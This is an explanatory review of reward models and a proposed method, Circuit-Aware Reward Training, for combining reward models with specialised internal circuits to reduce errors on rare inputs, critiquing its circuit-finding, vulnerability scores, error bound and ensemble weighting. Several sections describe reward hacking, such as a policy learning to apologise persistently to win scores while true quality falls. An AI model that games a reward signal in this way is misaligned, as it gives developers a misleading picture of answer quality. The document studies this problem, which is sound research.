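# Combining reward models with different specialised circuits to reduce errors on rare inputs

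## Reward models, rare inputs and the proposal to combine specialists

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how highly people would rate the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models because human raters cannot read every answer produced during training. The scores contain errors, which tend to be larger on kinds of input that are rare in the reward model's own training data. A language model trained to earn high scores can end up producing answers that score highly because of these errors. One common remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same answer and a rule combines their scores into one. Jing Liu's *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (September 2025) proposed an ensemble whose members would have internal machinery that specialises in different rare kinds of input. Their scores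 would be weighted to minimise the error on those inputs.

### From comparisons to scores

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good demonstrations are expensive and that, for qualities such as tone or safety, people can compare two answers much more easily than they can write the ideal one. Developers therefore next collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In the survey's running example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change.

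To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that outputs words and attach one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network until its scores fit the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that still dominates practice according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the formula puts the probability that people prefer A to B at

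P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that the annotator prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.20 and the network changes little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

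The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and can shift from one prompt to the next. This is harmless in a single reward model but matters when several are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if two reward models have different zero points for the same prompt, the lower or the middle of their scores is meaningless. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

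### Two ways of using the scores

The policy is the language model whose answers the reward model scores, either to train the policy or to filter its answers. In best-of-n, the simplest use of a reward model, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much computation per answer but needs no further training of the policy.

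Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from sensible language, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise

average score − λ × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, averaged over the answers that the trained policy writes. The KL is zero if nothing has changed, and 0.69 if the policy has dropped half of its former output and doubled the probability of everything else. The number λ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Best-of-n also shifts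 the output, with a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64.

The penalty limits the damage that a faulty reward model can do, but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it does not correct the faults. It also limits improvements, because a policy must move away from its starting point to give better answers.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed.

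Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured the process during training. Their scores came from a language model that checks answers against a list of criteria rather than from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the policy was trained against them in the same way. Every 20 training steps, they took the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions and had two judges grade them: the judge used in training and a stronger one from another developer. At first both grades rose. Around step 240, the stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's grade kept rising to 72%. Because the stronger judge also makes mistakes, the researchers did not interpret the size of the gap, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one grade fall while the other rises. The same pattern has been known for some years in learned reward models.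 The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the gap between score and true quality grows along predictable curves as optimisation gets stronger.

Each score can be treated as the answer's true quality plus an error. Optimisation reliably finds the errors because choosing the answer with the highest score favours a large positive error as much as it favours high quality. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the answers that score highest. Liu, Shi and Sun make this argument and also argue that the mix of answers changes as the policy changes. The policy may come to write answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons used to train the reward model, so good accuracy on the old mix does not guarantee good accuracy on the new one.

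Optimising against a reward model can turn an error on a rare kind of answer into an error on most answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models this kind of penalised training as an exponential tilting. In the standard form of that result, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting policy writes a bad kind of answer 2% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 3 points above everything else, its share grows to 29% with λ at 1 and to 89% with λ at 0.5. With best-of-n, the chance that at least one such answer turns up among the samples, and therefore wins, is 8% with four samples and 73% with 64.

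Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated this unreliability experimentally. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models per task, again varying only the seed. On familiar data, the 25 reward models of each size for a task had similar accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models picked the human-preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of them from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 sampled answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. When reward models disagree about which answer is best, at least one of them is wrong, and ordinary test accuracy had not revealed these errors. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a related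 mismatch for reward models that are themselves text-writing language models, in which versions from the middle of training sometimes provided a better training signal than later ones.

### Common cases and rare cases

Liu describes the inputs to a reward model as a mixture of two distributions:

p = a · p_common + (1 − a) · p_rare

Here p_common covers the kinds of input that are common in the training data, p_rare covers the many kinds that are rare in it (the "long tail"), and a is the share of common cases. Average accuracy can be high almost regardless of how badly the reward model does on rare inputs. If 95% of cases are common and the model errs on 4% of those but on 40% of the rare ones, its judgements match people's 94% of the time.

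The best reward models do about that well on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives the top agreement with annotators as 94% there and 84% on its harder successor. Reward models do worse when the prompt asks for something specific. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to the same task in different styles, and then write prompts for which exactly one of the four is right. A question about armed robbery might ask for a precise legal definition, or for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best result among 24 reward models was 69.97% on pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and 49.27% on picking the right answer out of four, where guessing gives 25%. These prompts are unusually specific, which is only a rough proxy for being rare in the training data. Less common languages are a clearer example of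 rare inputs. *Relic* (2025), a study of Indic languages, observes that nearly all open reward models learn from comparisons in languages with plenty of data.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested how much a small reward model's success on a comparison between two answers depended on having seen it in training. They trained the model on 25 random subsets of the data, so that each comparison was included in 20 training runs and left out of five. The models memorised mostly easy comparisons, in which people had strongly preferred one answer. On comparisons they had not seen, they relied too heavily on simple cues such as the length of the answer and whether it complied with the request.

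An input in the mixture must mean a prompt together with an answer. Training changes the answers but not the prompts, so a policy can produce a rare input from an ordinary question by answering it in a way that nobody in the training data did. Liu also gives no rule for deciding which inputs belong to the rare part, and everything later in the proposal depends on that decision.

Liu goes further and argues that reward hacking is fundamentally a failure to generalise to rare cases. This seems partly right, since the answers a hacked reward model favours are often strange. But the model can learn the cue behind them from common cases, where people often do prefer longer or more compliant answers. It can then go wrong only when optimisation pushes that cue to an extreme, and more attention to rare cases would not obviously remove the cue.

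### Circuit-Aware Reward Training

A circuit is a group of a network's internal components that together carry out an identifiable part of its computation. Liu starts from earlier findings about language models. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found neurons with an exceptionally strong influence on the prediction of rare tokens, which are words and word fragments that seldom occur in training text. They reported that these neurons tend to be active together. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) adds that such neurons are scattered through the network rather than grouped in a separate module. Liu hypothesises that reward models contain something similar for rare cases of human preference. This is a large step, because a rare case of preference may consist entirely of common words and so be harder to see in the text than a rare word.

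Circuit-Aware Reward Training, or CART, builds a procedure on this hypothesis. It first looks for specialised circuits, which are more active on rare cases than on common ones by more than a set threshold. It then gives each circuit a vulnerability score, which combines how erratically the circuit responds to similar inputs, how much a small change in its activity affects the reward, and how small a share of the rare cases activates it. To repair the most vulnerable circuits, CART uses additional training on rare cases. Finally, it combines several reward models "with complementary circuit specializations" by taking a weighted sum of their scores. The weights sum to one, and Liu suggests fitting them to rare cases.

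Liu introduces the ensemble, the last step in CART, to compensate for "residual vulnerabilities", meaning the weaknesses that remain in the individual reward models after repair. The ensemble therefore has to deal with the errors that targeted training failed to remove.

The theoretical part of the paper states that the error on rare cases is at most the error on common cases plus two terms. The first grows with the number of specialised circuits and shrinks with the number of rare training examples, halving when that number quadruples. The second grows with the difference in behaviour between specialised circuits and the rest. Liu does not derive this bound. Taken at face value, it is also hard to reconcile with the ensemble step, because specialised circuits raise the limit on error in the bound, while the ensemble relies on them to reduce error. Both could be true if the circuits of different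 reward models fail on different inputs, but the paper does not argue for this.

CART is only a proposal so far. Liu, the sole author, calls the work a position paper and reports no experiments, so the paper gives no values for its measures on any actual reward model. The text also describes high consistency in a circuit as a weakness, while the formula for vulnerability counts low consistency as one. Liu concedes that finding circuits takes a lot of computation, that real circuits may overlap or change with context, and that testing on rare cases will need new benchmarks.

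As of December 2026, there appears to be no revised version of the paper and no independent test of it. The closest work is *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which presents software for examining the insides of reward models and compares the components at work in two of them. Nadaf describes such study of reward models as "almost non-existent". The comparison covers broad categories such as helpfulness and safety, but it does not separate common cases from rare ones or mention CART.

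Any case for the ensemble step therefore has to come from work done for other purposes, and it has to support three claims. The first is that reward models contain specialised circuits. The second is that these circuits differ between reward models. CART assumes this but does nothing to bring it about, because its combined training objective applies to one reward model at a time and has no term that would make the ensemble's members differ. The third claim is that a weighted sum of scores turns these differences into smaller errors on rare cases. Different circuits alone don't guarantee this, since two reward models can compute the same wrong score in different ways.

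## Finding specialised circuits in a reward model

Someone must find a reward model's specialised circuits before CART can repair them or pick reward models whose circuits complement each other. Liu proposes writing the score as a sum over circuits, looking for neurons that behave differently on rare inputs, grouping them into circuits, and checking that the circuits affect the score. Another formula ranks the circuits by how easily a policy could exploit them.

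### Writing the score as a sum

A reward model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A neuron is a single number computed inside an MLP, and its activation is its value for a given input. Each attention part and MLP adds its output to a running vector, and the last step multiplies the final vector by fixed weights to produce the score.

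Liu writes the score of an input x, now meaning a prompt together with an answer, as

r(x) = w₁ · c₁(x) + w₂ · c₂(x) + … + wₖ · cₖ(x) + rest(x)

Here cᵢ(x) is the activation of circuit i, wᵢ is its weight in the score, and rest(x) is the part of the score that the circuits leave out. The equation holds for any network and any choice of circuits, because rest(x) can take any value. It is informative only if rest(x) is small, and Liu sets no limit on its size. The paper also doesn't explain how to reduce a group of many neurons to the single number cᵢ(x).

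Nadaf splits the score into an exact sum, using the fact that the parts of a network add their outputs together. In a reward model with 32 layers, the score is the sum of the contributions of the 64 attention and MLP parts, the input vectors and a constant. But a whole MLP part contains thousands of neurons, so this split is much too coarse to isolate a circuit that deals with one kind of rare case.

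In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) get a finer breakdown by building a different kind of reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as profanity. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discard the later layers and compute the score as a weighted sum of features, so rest(x) is zero by construction. Their largest version has a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active on any input.

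In this model, a feature that responds to advice about hacking and card theft has a negative weight, and one that responds to calculations and programming has a positive weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose while other scores hardly changed. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model nearly twice its size. Its score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained dictionary, so the trained features seem to help.

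The feature labels may be inaccurate, because a language model wrote them after reading example texts. For instance, one positively weighted feature is labelled "ethical considerations", but its examples include a stock closing line that invites further questions. Features for rare cases are the hardest to label because they almost never activate, so there are few examples to read. Still, a reward model of this kind would make Liu's sum precise, and researchers could test each feature directly for specialisation. Zhang and colleagues did not compare rare inputs with common ones.

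### Testing for specialisation

Liu calls a circuit specialised if

average of |cᵢ(x)| over rare inputs − average of |cᵢ(x)| over common inputs > τ

where τ is a threshold. The outcome depends on the units in which one measures activation. Suppose that a circuit's activation averages 0.6 on rare inputs and 0.4 on common ones, and that τ is 0.5. The circuit fails the test. Now multiply its activation by ten and divide its weight wᵢ by ten. Every score stays the same, but the difference is 2 and the circuit passes. A usable test would have to measure the circuit's contribution in points of reward, wᵢ · cᵢ(x), or compare the difference with the circuit's normal variation.

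To find candidates, Liu calculates each neuron's average activation on rare inputs minus its average activation on common inputs, and keeps the neurons for which this difference is large in either direction. Unlike the definition, the search doesn't take absolute values before averaging, so it can miss neurons that meet the definition. For example, a neuron that is at +3 on half of the rare inputs, at −3 on the other half and at zero on common inputs has a difference of 3 under the definition but 0 in the search. That neuron might be exactly the one that separates good rare answers from bad ones. *SAFER* (2025), an earlier project on safety features in a reward model, compares activations on preferred answers with activations on rejected ones, which would catch such a neuron.

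The next step is to group the candidates using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for two independent neurons, and 0.69 nats for two neurons that are always on together, for half of the inputs. Liu subtracts two neurons' mutual information on common inputs from their mutual information on rare inputs, and assigns pairs with a high result to the same circuit.

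Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when samples are small, which distorts this comparison. With activations sorted into ten bins, the usual estimate for two unrelated neurons is about 0.08 with 500 inputs and 0.004 with 10,000. Unrelated neurons would therefore tend to look as if they worked together on rare inputs, because there are fewer rare inputs. Sampling the same number of common inputs as rare ones would largely fix this.

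The last step is activation patching, which tests whether a circuit affects the score. Nadaf's software does this for pairs of answers. It runs the reward model on the worse answer and stores the activations of the component under study. It then runs the model on the better answer, but substitutes the stored activations at that component. The rest of the computation runs as usual, and the change in the score is the component's effect. If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, and the patch lowers the better answer's score to 1.1, the component accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5-point difference. Patching from the better answer into the worse one shows whether the component can raise the score by itself. A cruder variant sets the activations to zero.

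The choice of substitute can change the result. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs. Patching is also slow. According to Nadaf, patching all 64 parts of an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 30 minutes for one pair of answers on one high-end processor.

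CART would need even more runs than this, because Liu asks only for the effect on the reward, while CART needs circuits that are specialised for rare inputs. A circuit with a large effect on rare inputs may matter just as much on common ones, so one would have to patch it on both kinds of input and compare the effects.

### Which circuits count as vulnerable

Liu rates each specialised circuit on three properties. Consistency is 1 minus the average distance of the circuit's activations from their mean, as a share of the largest activation, over a set of similar rare inputs. Activations of 4, 5 and 6 give a consistency of 0.89, and activations of 1, 1 and 10 give 0.60. Sensitivity is the largest change in the score that a small shift in the circuit's activation can cause, averaged over rare inputs. Coverage is the share of rare inputs on which the activation exceeds a further threshold. Together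 they give

vulnerability = α · (1 − consistency) + β · sensitivity + γ · (1 − coverage)

where the user chooses α, β and γ.

Liu describes high consistency as a danger in the text but treats it as a strength in the formula. Both positions have some merit. If a circuit reacts erratically to similar inputs, a policy that tries many wordings will eventually find one with an undeserved high score. But a single trick will work on every prompt if the circuit is consistently wrong, as in the reward model that gave high scores to apologies. Which danger is greater depends on whether the circuit's contribution is correct, which the formula does not measure.

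The same gap affects sensitivity and coverage. In Liu's sum, shifting a circuit's activation by a small amount ε changes the score by wᵢ · ε, whatever the input. Sensitivity is therefore the size of the circuit's weight times ε, so every important circuit counts as vulnerable, including the correct ones. A well-specialised circuit can also be expected to have low coverage. Suppose a circuit recognises legal questions in Tamil and activates on 1% of rare inputs. Its coverage of 0.01 is close to the worst possible value even if it judges those questions perfectly. The ensemble step relies on reward models with such narrow circuits, but CART would select those circuits for repair.

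The repair can also do harm, because one term in CART's training objective penalises the variance of a vulnerable circuit's activation across all rare inputs. The variance is lowest when the activation is the same for every rare answer, and the circuit then no longer helps to tell good rare answers from bad ones.

The formula is based on the assumption that circuits for rare cases receive little training signal and therefore make overconfident and inconsistent predictions. This is plausible, but activity on rare inputs is not enough to show it. A circuit may be active on those inputs because it handles them well, or because it reuses a skill that the model learned thoroughly from common cases. Showing that a circuit causes errors would require trusted labels, meaning judgements of answer quality from a source outside the reward models, such as careful human raters. One could then check whether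 the scores are wrong on the inputs that activate the circuit, and whether patching it reduces the error.

### The error bound

Written out, the bound that Liu states without proof is

error on rare cases ≤ error on common cases + C · √(m · log(1/δ) / N) + β · D

Here m is the number of specialised circuits, N is the number of rare training examples, D is the difference in behaviour between specialised circuits and the rest, and δ is presumably the accepted probability that the bound fails. The paper gives no formula for D and no values for the constants C and β.

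A simple hypothetical case appears to contradict the bound. A reward model has a single circuit, which measures answer length. People always prefer the longer answer on common cases and the shorter one on rare cases, while lengths follow the same distribution in both. The reward model gets every common comparison right and every rare one wrong. Its circuit is equally active on both kinds of input, so it has no specialised circuits. This makes m zero and leaves nothing to compare in D. The bound therefore implies that the error is no higher on rare cases than on common ones, which is false here.

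One could avoid this by defining D to be large when specialised circuits are missing. But Liu concludes from the bound that error on rare cases rises with the number of specialised circuits, and in this example the problem is that there are none. Another problem is that raising the threshold τ until no circuit qualifies makes m zero without changing the reward model or its errors. It seems best to treat the bound as a conjecture about which quantities might matter.

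### Rare-token neurons in language models

Liu and colleagues found the rare-token neurons that inspired CART by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activation and measuring how much the model's error in predicting rare tokens changed. About 1.7% of the neurons had more influence than expected from the trend among the others, and this group emerged gradually during training. The ranking ignores the direction of the change, so a neuron that reduces the error on rare tokens counts the same as one that increases it.

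A follow-up, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), found this excess influence in the top 15 to 20 neurons for rare tokens but none for common tokens. This is reasonable evidence for some form of specialisation, although Liu describes the findings as correlational. All of these studies looked for the neurons only in the network's last MLP.

It is less clear whether the neurons form circuits. Liu and colleagues describe them as a coordinated subnetwork, but the activations of neurons that boost rare tokens had average correlations of only 0.004 to 0.036 across five models, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. Liu and colleagues then searched for clusters of neurons with correlated activations and found no more clustering than among random neurons. *Distributed Specialization* repeated the search using mutual information, the measure that CART uses for grouping. The clustering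 score was higher than for random neurons in all five models, for instance 0.39 against 0.17, but significantly so in only one. The paper's conclusion that the neurons are scattered rests partly on this result, but the difference went the same way in every model, so some grouping is hard to rule out. This is the closest thing to a test of CART's grouping step, and it gives the step little support.

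The definition of "rare" also varied. Liu and colleagues drew their rare tokens from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. *Distributed Specialization* used the lowest 15%, after excluding the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. A policy under optimisation may well produce inputs as unusual as the excluded tokens.

A circuit can also look specialised without computing anything different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied circuit-finding methods to a single task, drawing the input tokens from different frequency bands. The resulting circuits had different structures but carried out the same computation.

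It is uncertain how much of this carries over to reward models. The neurons sit directly before the layer that turns activations into word probabilities, and developers remove that layer when they build a reward model. The neurons' role in handling rare words may not survive training on comparisons.

### Evidence from inside reward models

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found neurons in reward models whose activations rise or fall with an answer's length, bold text or exclamation marks. Most of these neurons were in early layers.

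In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied broader categories by training 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. In each model, they set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. A reward model can therefore have neurons that support one kind of judgement and interfere with another.

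The separation was far from complete. The neurons selected in the helpfulness models and those selected in the harmlessness models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% expected by chance. The shared neurons also had the largest effect on performance. In models trained on both kinds of comparison, setting them to zero lowered performance by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons unique to either goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

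Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-goal models into the mixed ones. They scored the outcome from −1 (the two sources always moved accuracy in opposite directions) to +1 (they always moved it in the same direction). On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.5 and random neurons scored 0.375, which suggests a real conflict. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were −0.04 and 0.09, which is weak evidence of conflict at best.

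Both goals are common in the training data, so this study does not show that circuits for rare cases exist. It does suggest a difficulty for CART. If the neurons for two broad and partly opposed goals overlap this much, those for many narrow rare cases probably do too, so repairing one circuit may disturb others.

Nadaf examined two larger reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM (which combines 19 separately labelled scores), on about 695 pairs of answers each. In one analysis, Nadaf ranked the parts of each model by attribution, or how much each part adds to the difference between the two answers' scores in the exact sum described above. Each model's last MLP ranked in the top ten for at least 96% of pairs.

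Patching produced a very different ranking. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the last three MLP parts had the largest attributions, but the first two layers had the largest patching effects. The rank correlation between the two measures, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, averaged −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Nadaf patched only one pair in each of three quality categories, so each average is based on three pairs, not 695.

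The patching effects may partly be artefacts. The largest was 30 points, while the two answers in a helpfulness pair differed by 6.4 points on average. If the patch only transferred a preference from one answer to the other, its effect should be roughly the size of that difference. A much larger effect suggests that the patch corrupted information that later layers use, and Nadaf warns that patching can push activations outside their normal range.

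Even with these reservations, the disagreement is a problem for CART, which also picks its candidates by observing activations. If activity is a poor guide to causal importance, the patching check will reject many candidates, and it cannot recover important neurons that the search missed.

Nadaf also reports how much the ten parts with the largest attributions overlap between quality categories, such as helpfulness and safety. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, so ArmoRM seems to use more varied parts for different judgements. These figures compare categories within one model, so they do not show whether the two models' circuits differ from each other.

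For the other result, Nadaf did compare the models, tracking how the difference between the two answers' scores builds up from layer to layer. The correlations between Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM were 0.81 to 0.85, again from single pairs. Any two curves that start near zero and climb towards the end will correlate strongly, and the timing does not show which neurons produce the difference.

### Different circuits and different errors

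CART's ensemble step calls for reward models with complementary circuits, but Liu does not explain how to measure complementarity. One could compare the models' features, the overall structure of their activations, or their errors.

Features are hard to match across separately trained models because the models' neurons and activations do not line up. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a remedy called a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that represents the activations of several models with one shared dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses one to compare language models from different developers, and reserves part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. The paper tests the shared part by using it to translate a direction that makes one model sycophantic into the other model's activations. The translated direction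 makes the other model sycophantic too.

Applied to two reward models, the same method could show which features active on rare inputs belong to only one model. However, the number of exclusive features would not measure how different the models are, because the researchers set it in advance (5% of the dictionary in that test). Training a separate dictionary for each reward model would be a worse way to compare them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model with different random seeds, and in one case only 30% of 131,000 features were shared across seeds. Two identical reward models could therefore appear to have mostly different features.

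Comparing the overall structure of two reward models' activations does not require features. For a set of rare inputs, one calculates how similar each pair of inputs is in each model's activations, then correlates the two lists of similarities. But this comparison includes everything the activations contain, while the score depends on a single direction among thousands, so two models could represent a text almost identically and score it differently.

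The most direct measure is how often two reward models are wrong on the same inputs, but it requires trusted labels. If each model gets 300 of 1,000 labelled rare comparisons wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 90. If both are wrong on 270, the second model can correct at most 30 of the first model's errors, however different its circuits are.

Such an overlap can easily arise between models with different circuits. Training pushes each reward model towards scores that fit the annotators' choices, but it doesn't determine how the network computes them. If annotators tended to prefer long answers, one reward model may learn to track the number of words and another the number of paragraphs. The two circuits may have nothing in common, but both will overrate a padded answer. In Liu's sum, contributions of 2 and 1 in one model and of 0.5 and 2.5 in another give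 the same score of 3. If the answer deserves a 1, both models overrate it by 2.

Studies of circuits in other networks support this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on toy tasks and found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also found alternative circuits in language models, and found more of them when the model had low confidence in its answer. Reward models are probably less confident on rare inputs, so the circuit found for those inputs may depend as much on the search method as on the model. Models with similar circuits can also make different errors, because the shared neurons in Tanwar and Atanasova's models could raise or lower the score depending on the training data.

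Circuits would still be useful if differences between them predicted differences in errors, because developers could then choose ensemble members for rare cases that nobody has labelled. Testing this would require a varied collection of reward models, a measure of how much their circuits differ on rare inputs, and trusted labels for a sample of those inputs. The test would check whether pairs of models with more different circuits share fewer errors, after controlling for differences in training data and base model, which can be seen without examining their circuits. None of these studies tried this, and until someone does, a developer who has labels for rare cases has more reason to compare models' errors than their circuits.

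## Fitting one set of mixture weights to rare cases

CART's ensemble step depends on labelled rare cases. Liu combines the scores of k reward models into

R(x) = w₁ · r₁(x) + w₂ · r₂(x) + … + wₖ · rₖ(x), with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1

Here x is a prompt together with an answer, rᵢ(x) is the score from member i, and wᵢ now stands for that member's mixture weight. Liu suggests choosing the weights that minimise the average of

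(R(x) − y(x))²

over the labelled rare cases, where y(x) is the score that the answer deserves. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer solves almost instantly. The same weights then apply to every input, common or rare.

Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combined score is the weighted sum of the members' errors. The quantity to minimise therefore depends only on each member's mean squared error and the average product of each pair's errors. For five members, that is 15 numbers, five for the members and ten for the pairs. The calculation does not use the circuits, so two ensembles with completely different circuits would get the same weights if their scores agreed on the labelled cases. Circuits matter only earlier, when developers use them to repair reward models and choose the members.

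Fitting the weights leaves the member reward models unchanged. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes searching over the weights and the members' parameters together as too computationally demanding, so it builds its mixture in stages. Each new reward model learns to reduce the existing mixture's remaining error, and then gets a weight.

### Scales, labels and common cases

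A reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, which distorts squared error. Suppose a member ranks every answer perfectly, but its scores are 3 points too high on half of the prompts and 3 points too low on the other half. Its mean squared error is 9, so the fit will probably give it very little weight.

Differences in units cause a similar problem. Suppose the deserved scores have mean 0 and variance 1. One member returns the deserved score plus independent noise of variance 1, and another returns ten times the deserved score. The second member ranks every answer perfectly but gets a weight of only about 0.01, because a larger weight would make the combined scores much too big. The weights must sum to one, so the fit cannot shrink both to compensate.

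Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put their reward models on a common scale by subtracting a constant from each model's scores and dividing the result by another. They estimate the constants on data that they use for nothing else. They note that this does not necessarily remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. One could remove those by scoring several answers to each prompt and subtracting each model's average score for that prompt, then doing the same for the targets.

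The targets are harder to get, because CART needs a number for every labelled answer and annotators usually supply comparisons. *PoEM* (2026) uses a fit much like CART's, with centred member scores and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. But its target is a reward function that can score any answer, so it never runs out of labels.

One could try to estimate score differences from comparisons by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. If eight of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the implied difference is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If all ten agree, or if there is only one annotator, the implied difference is infinite. Many datasets also lack the vote counts, because, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* notes, they typically reduce several votes to a single majority decision.

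Fitting the weights directly to the comparisons seems simpler. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fit of this kind, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the weighted sum. Suppose one member scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other answer, and another member scores it 1 point below. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined difference is 1.1 and the loss is 0.29. With equal weights, the difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Offsets cancel because both answers belong to the same prompt, but differences in units remain, so a sensible version would also fit an overall scale factor.

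The other option is to collect ratings. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated raters in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. A language model rated 2,000 answers while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. The researchers then trained small models to predict these ratings from the scores of ten language-model judges, minimising squared error as CART does. The best of these models explained 58% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 50% for the judges' average after a fixed rescaling and 35% for the best single judge.

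More than half of the gain over the average seems to have come from better scaling. A baseline that only fitted a straight line from the old score to the rating explained 54% of the variance. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scales without changing the order of their scores, the variance explained by the plain average fell by up to 40%, while the trained combinations held up fairly well. Noise in the targets also limited the results. When each target was the mean rating of all 14 characters instead of the rating of one, the explained variance rose to about 70%.

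The labelled cases should also be ones that the members did not see in training. Liu uses the same symbol for the rare cases that guide circuit repair and those used to fit the mixture weights. If they are the same examples, a member that has memorised them will appear more accurate than it is and get too much weight. This is a realistic danger, because Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova found that reward models memorise some of their training comparisons.

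Finally, fitting the weights only to rare cases can make the mixture worse on common ones. Suppose member A has a mean squared error of 1 on common cases and 4 on rare ones, member B has the reverse, and their errors are independent and average zero. Fitting to rare cases gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8. The mixture's error is then 0.8 on rare cases and 2.6 on common ones, while a plain average has an error of 1.25 on both. If 95% of inputs are common, the fitted mixture has an overall error of 2.51, about twice that of the plain average. Developers could avoid this by including common cases in the fit, or by rejecting any weights that raise the error on common cases above a set limit.

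### The best weights for two members

The mathematics of such mixtures predates reward models. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using each set's past errors to set its weight, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Clemen (1989) writes in *Combining forecasts* that most forecasters regard this paper and slightly earlier work by Reid as the start of the field.

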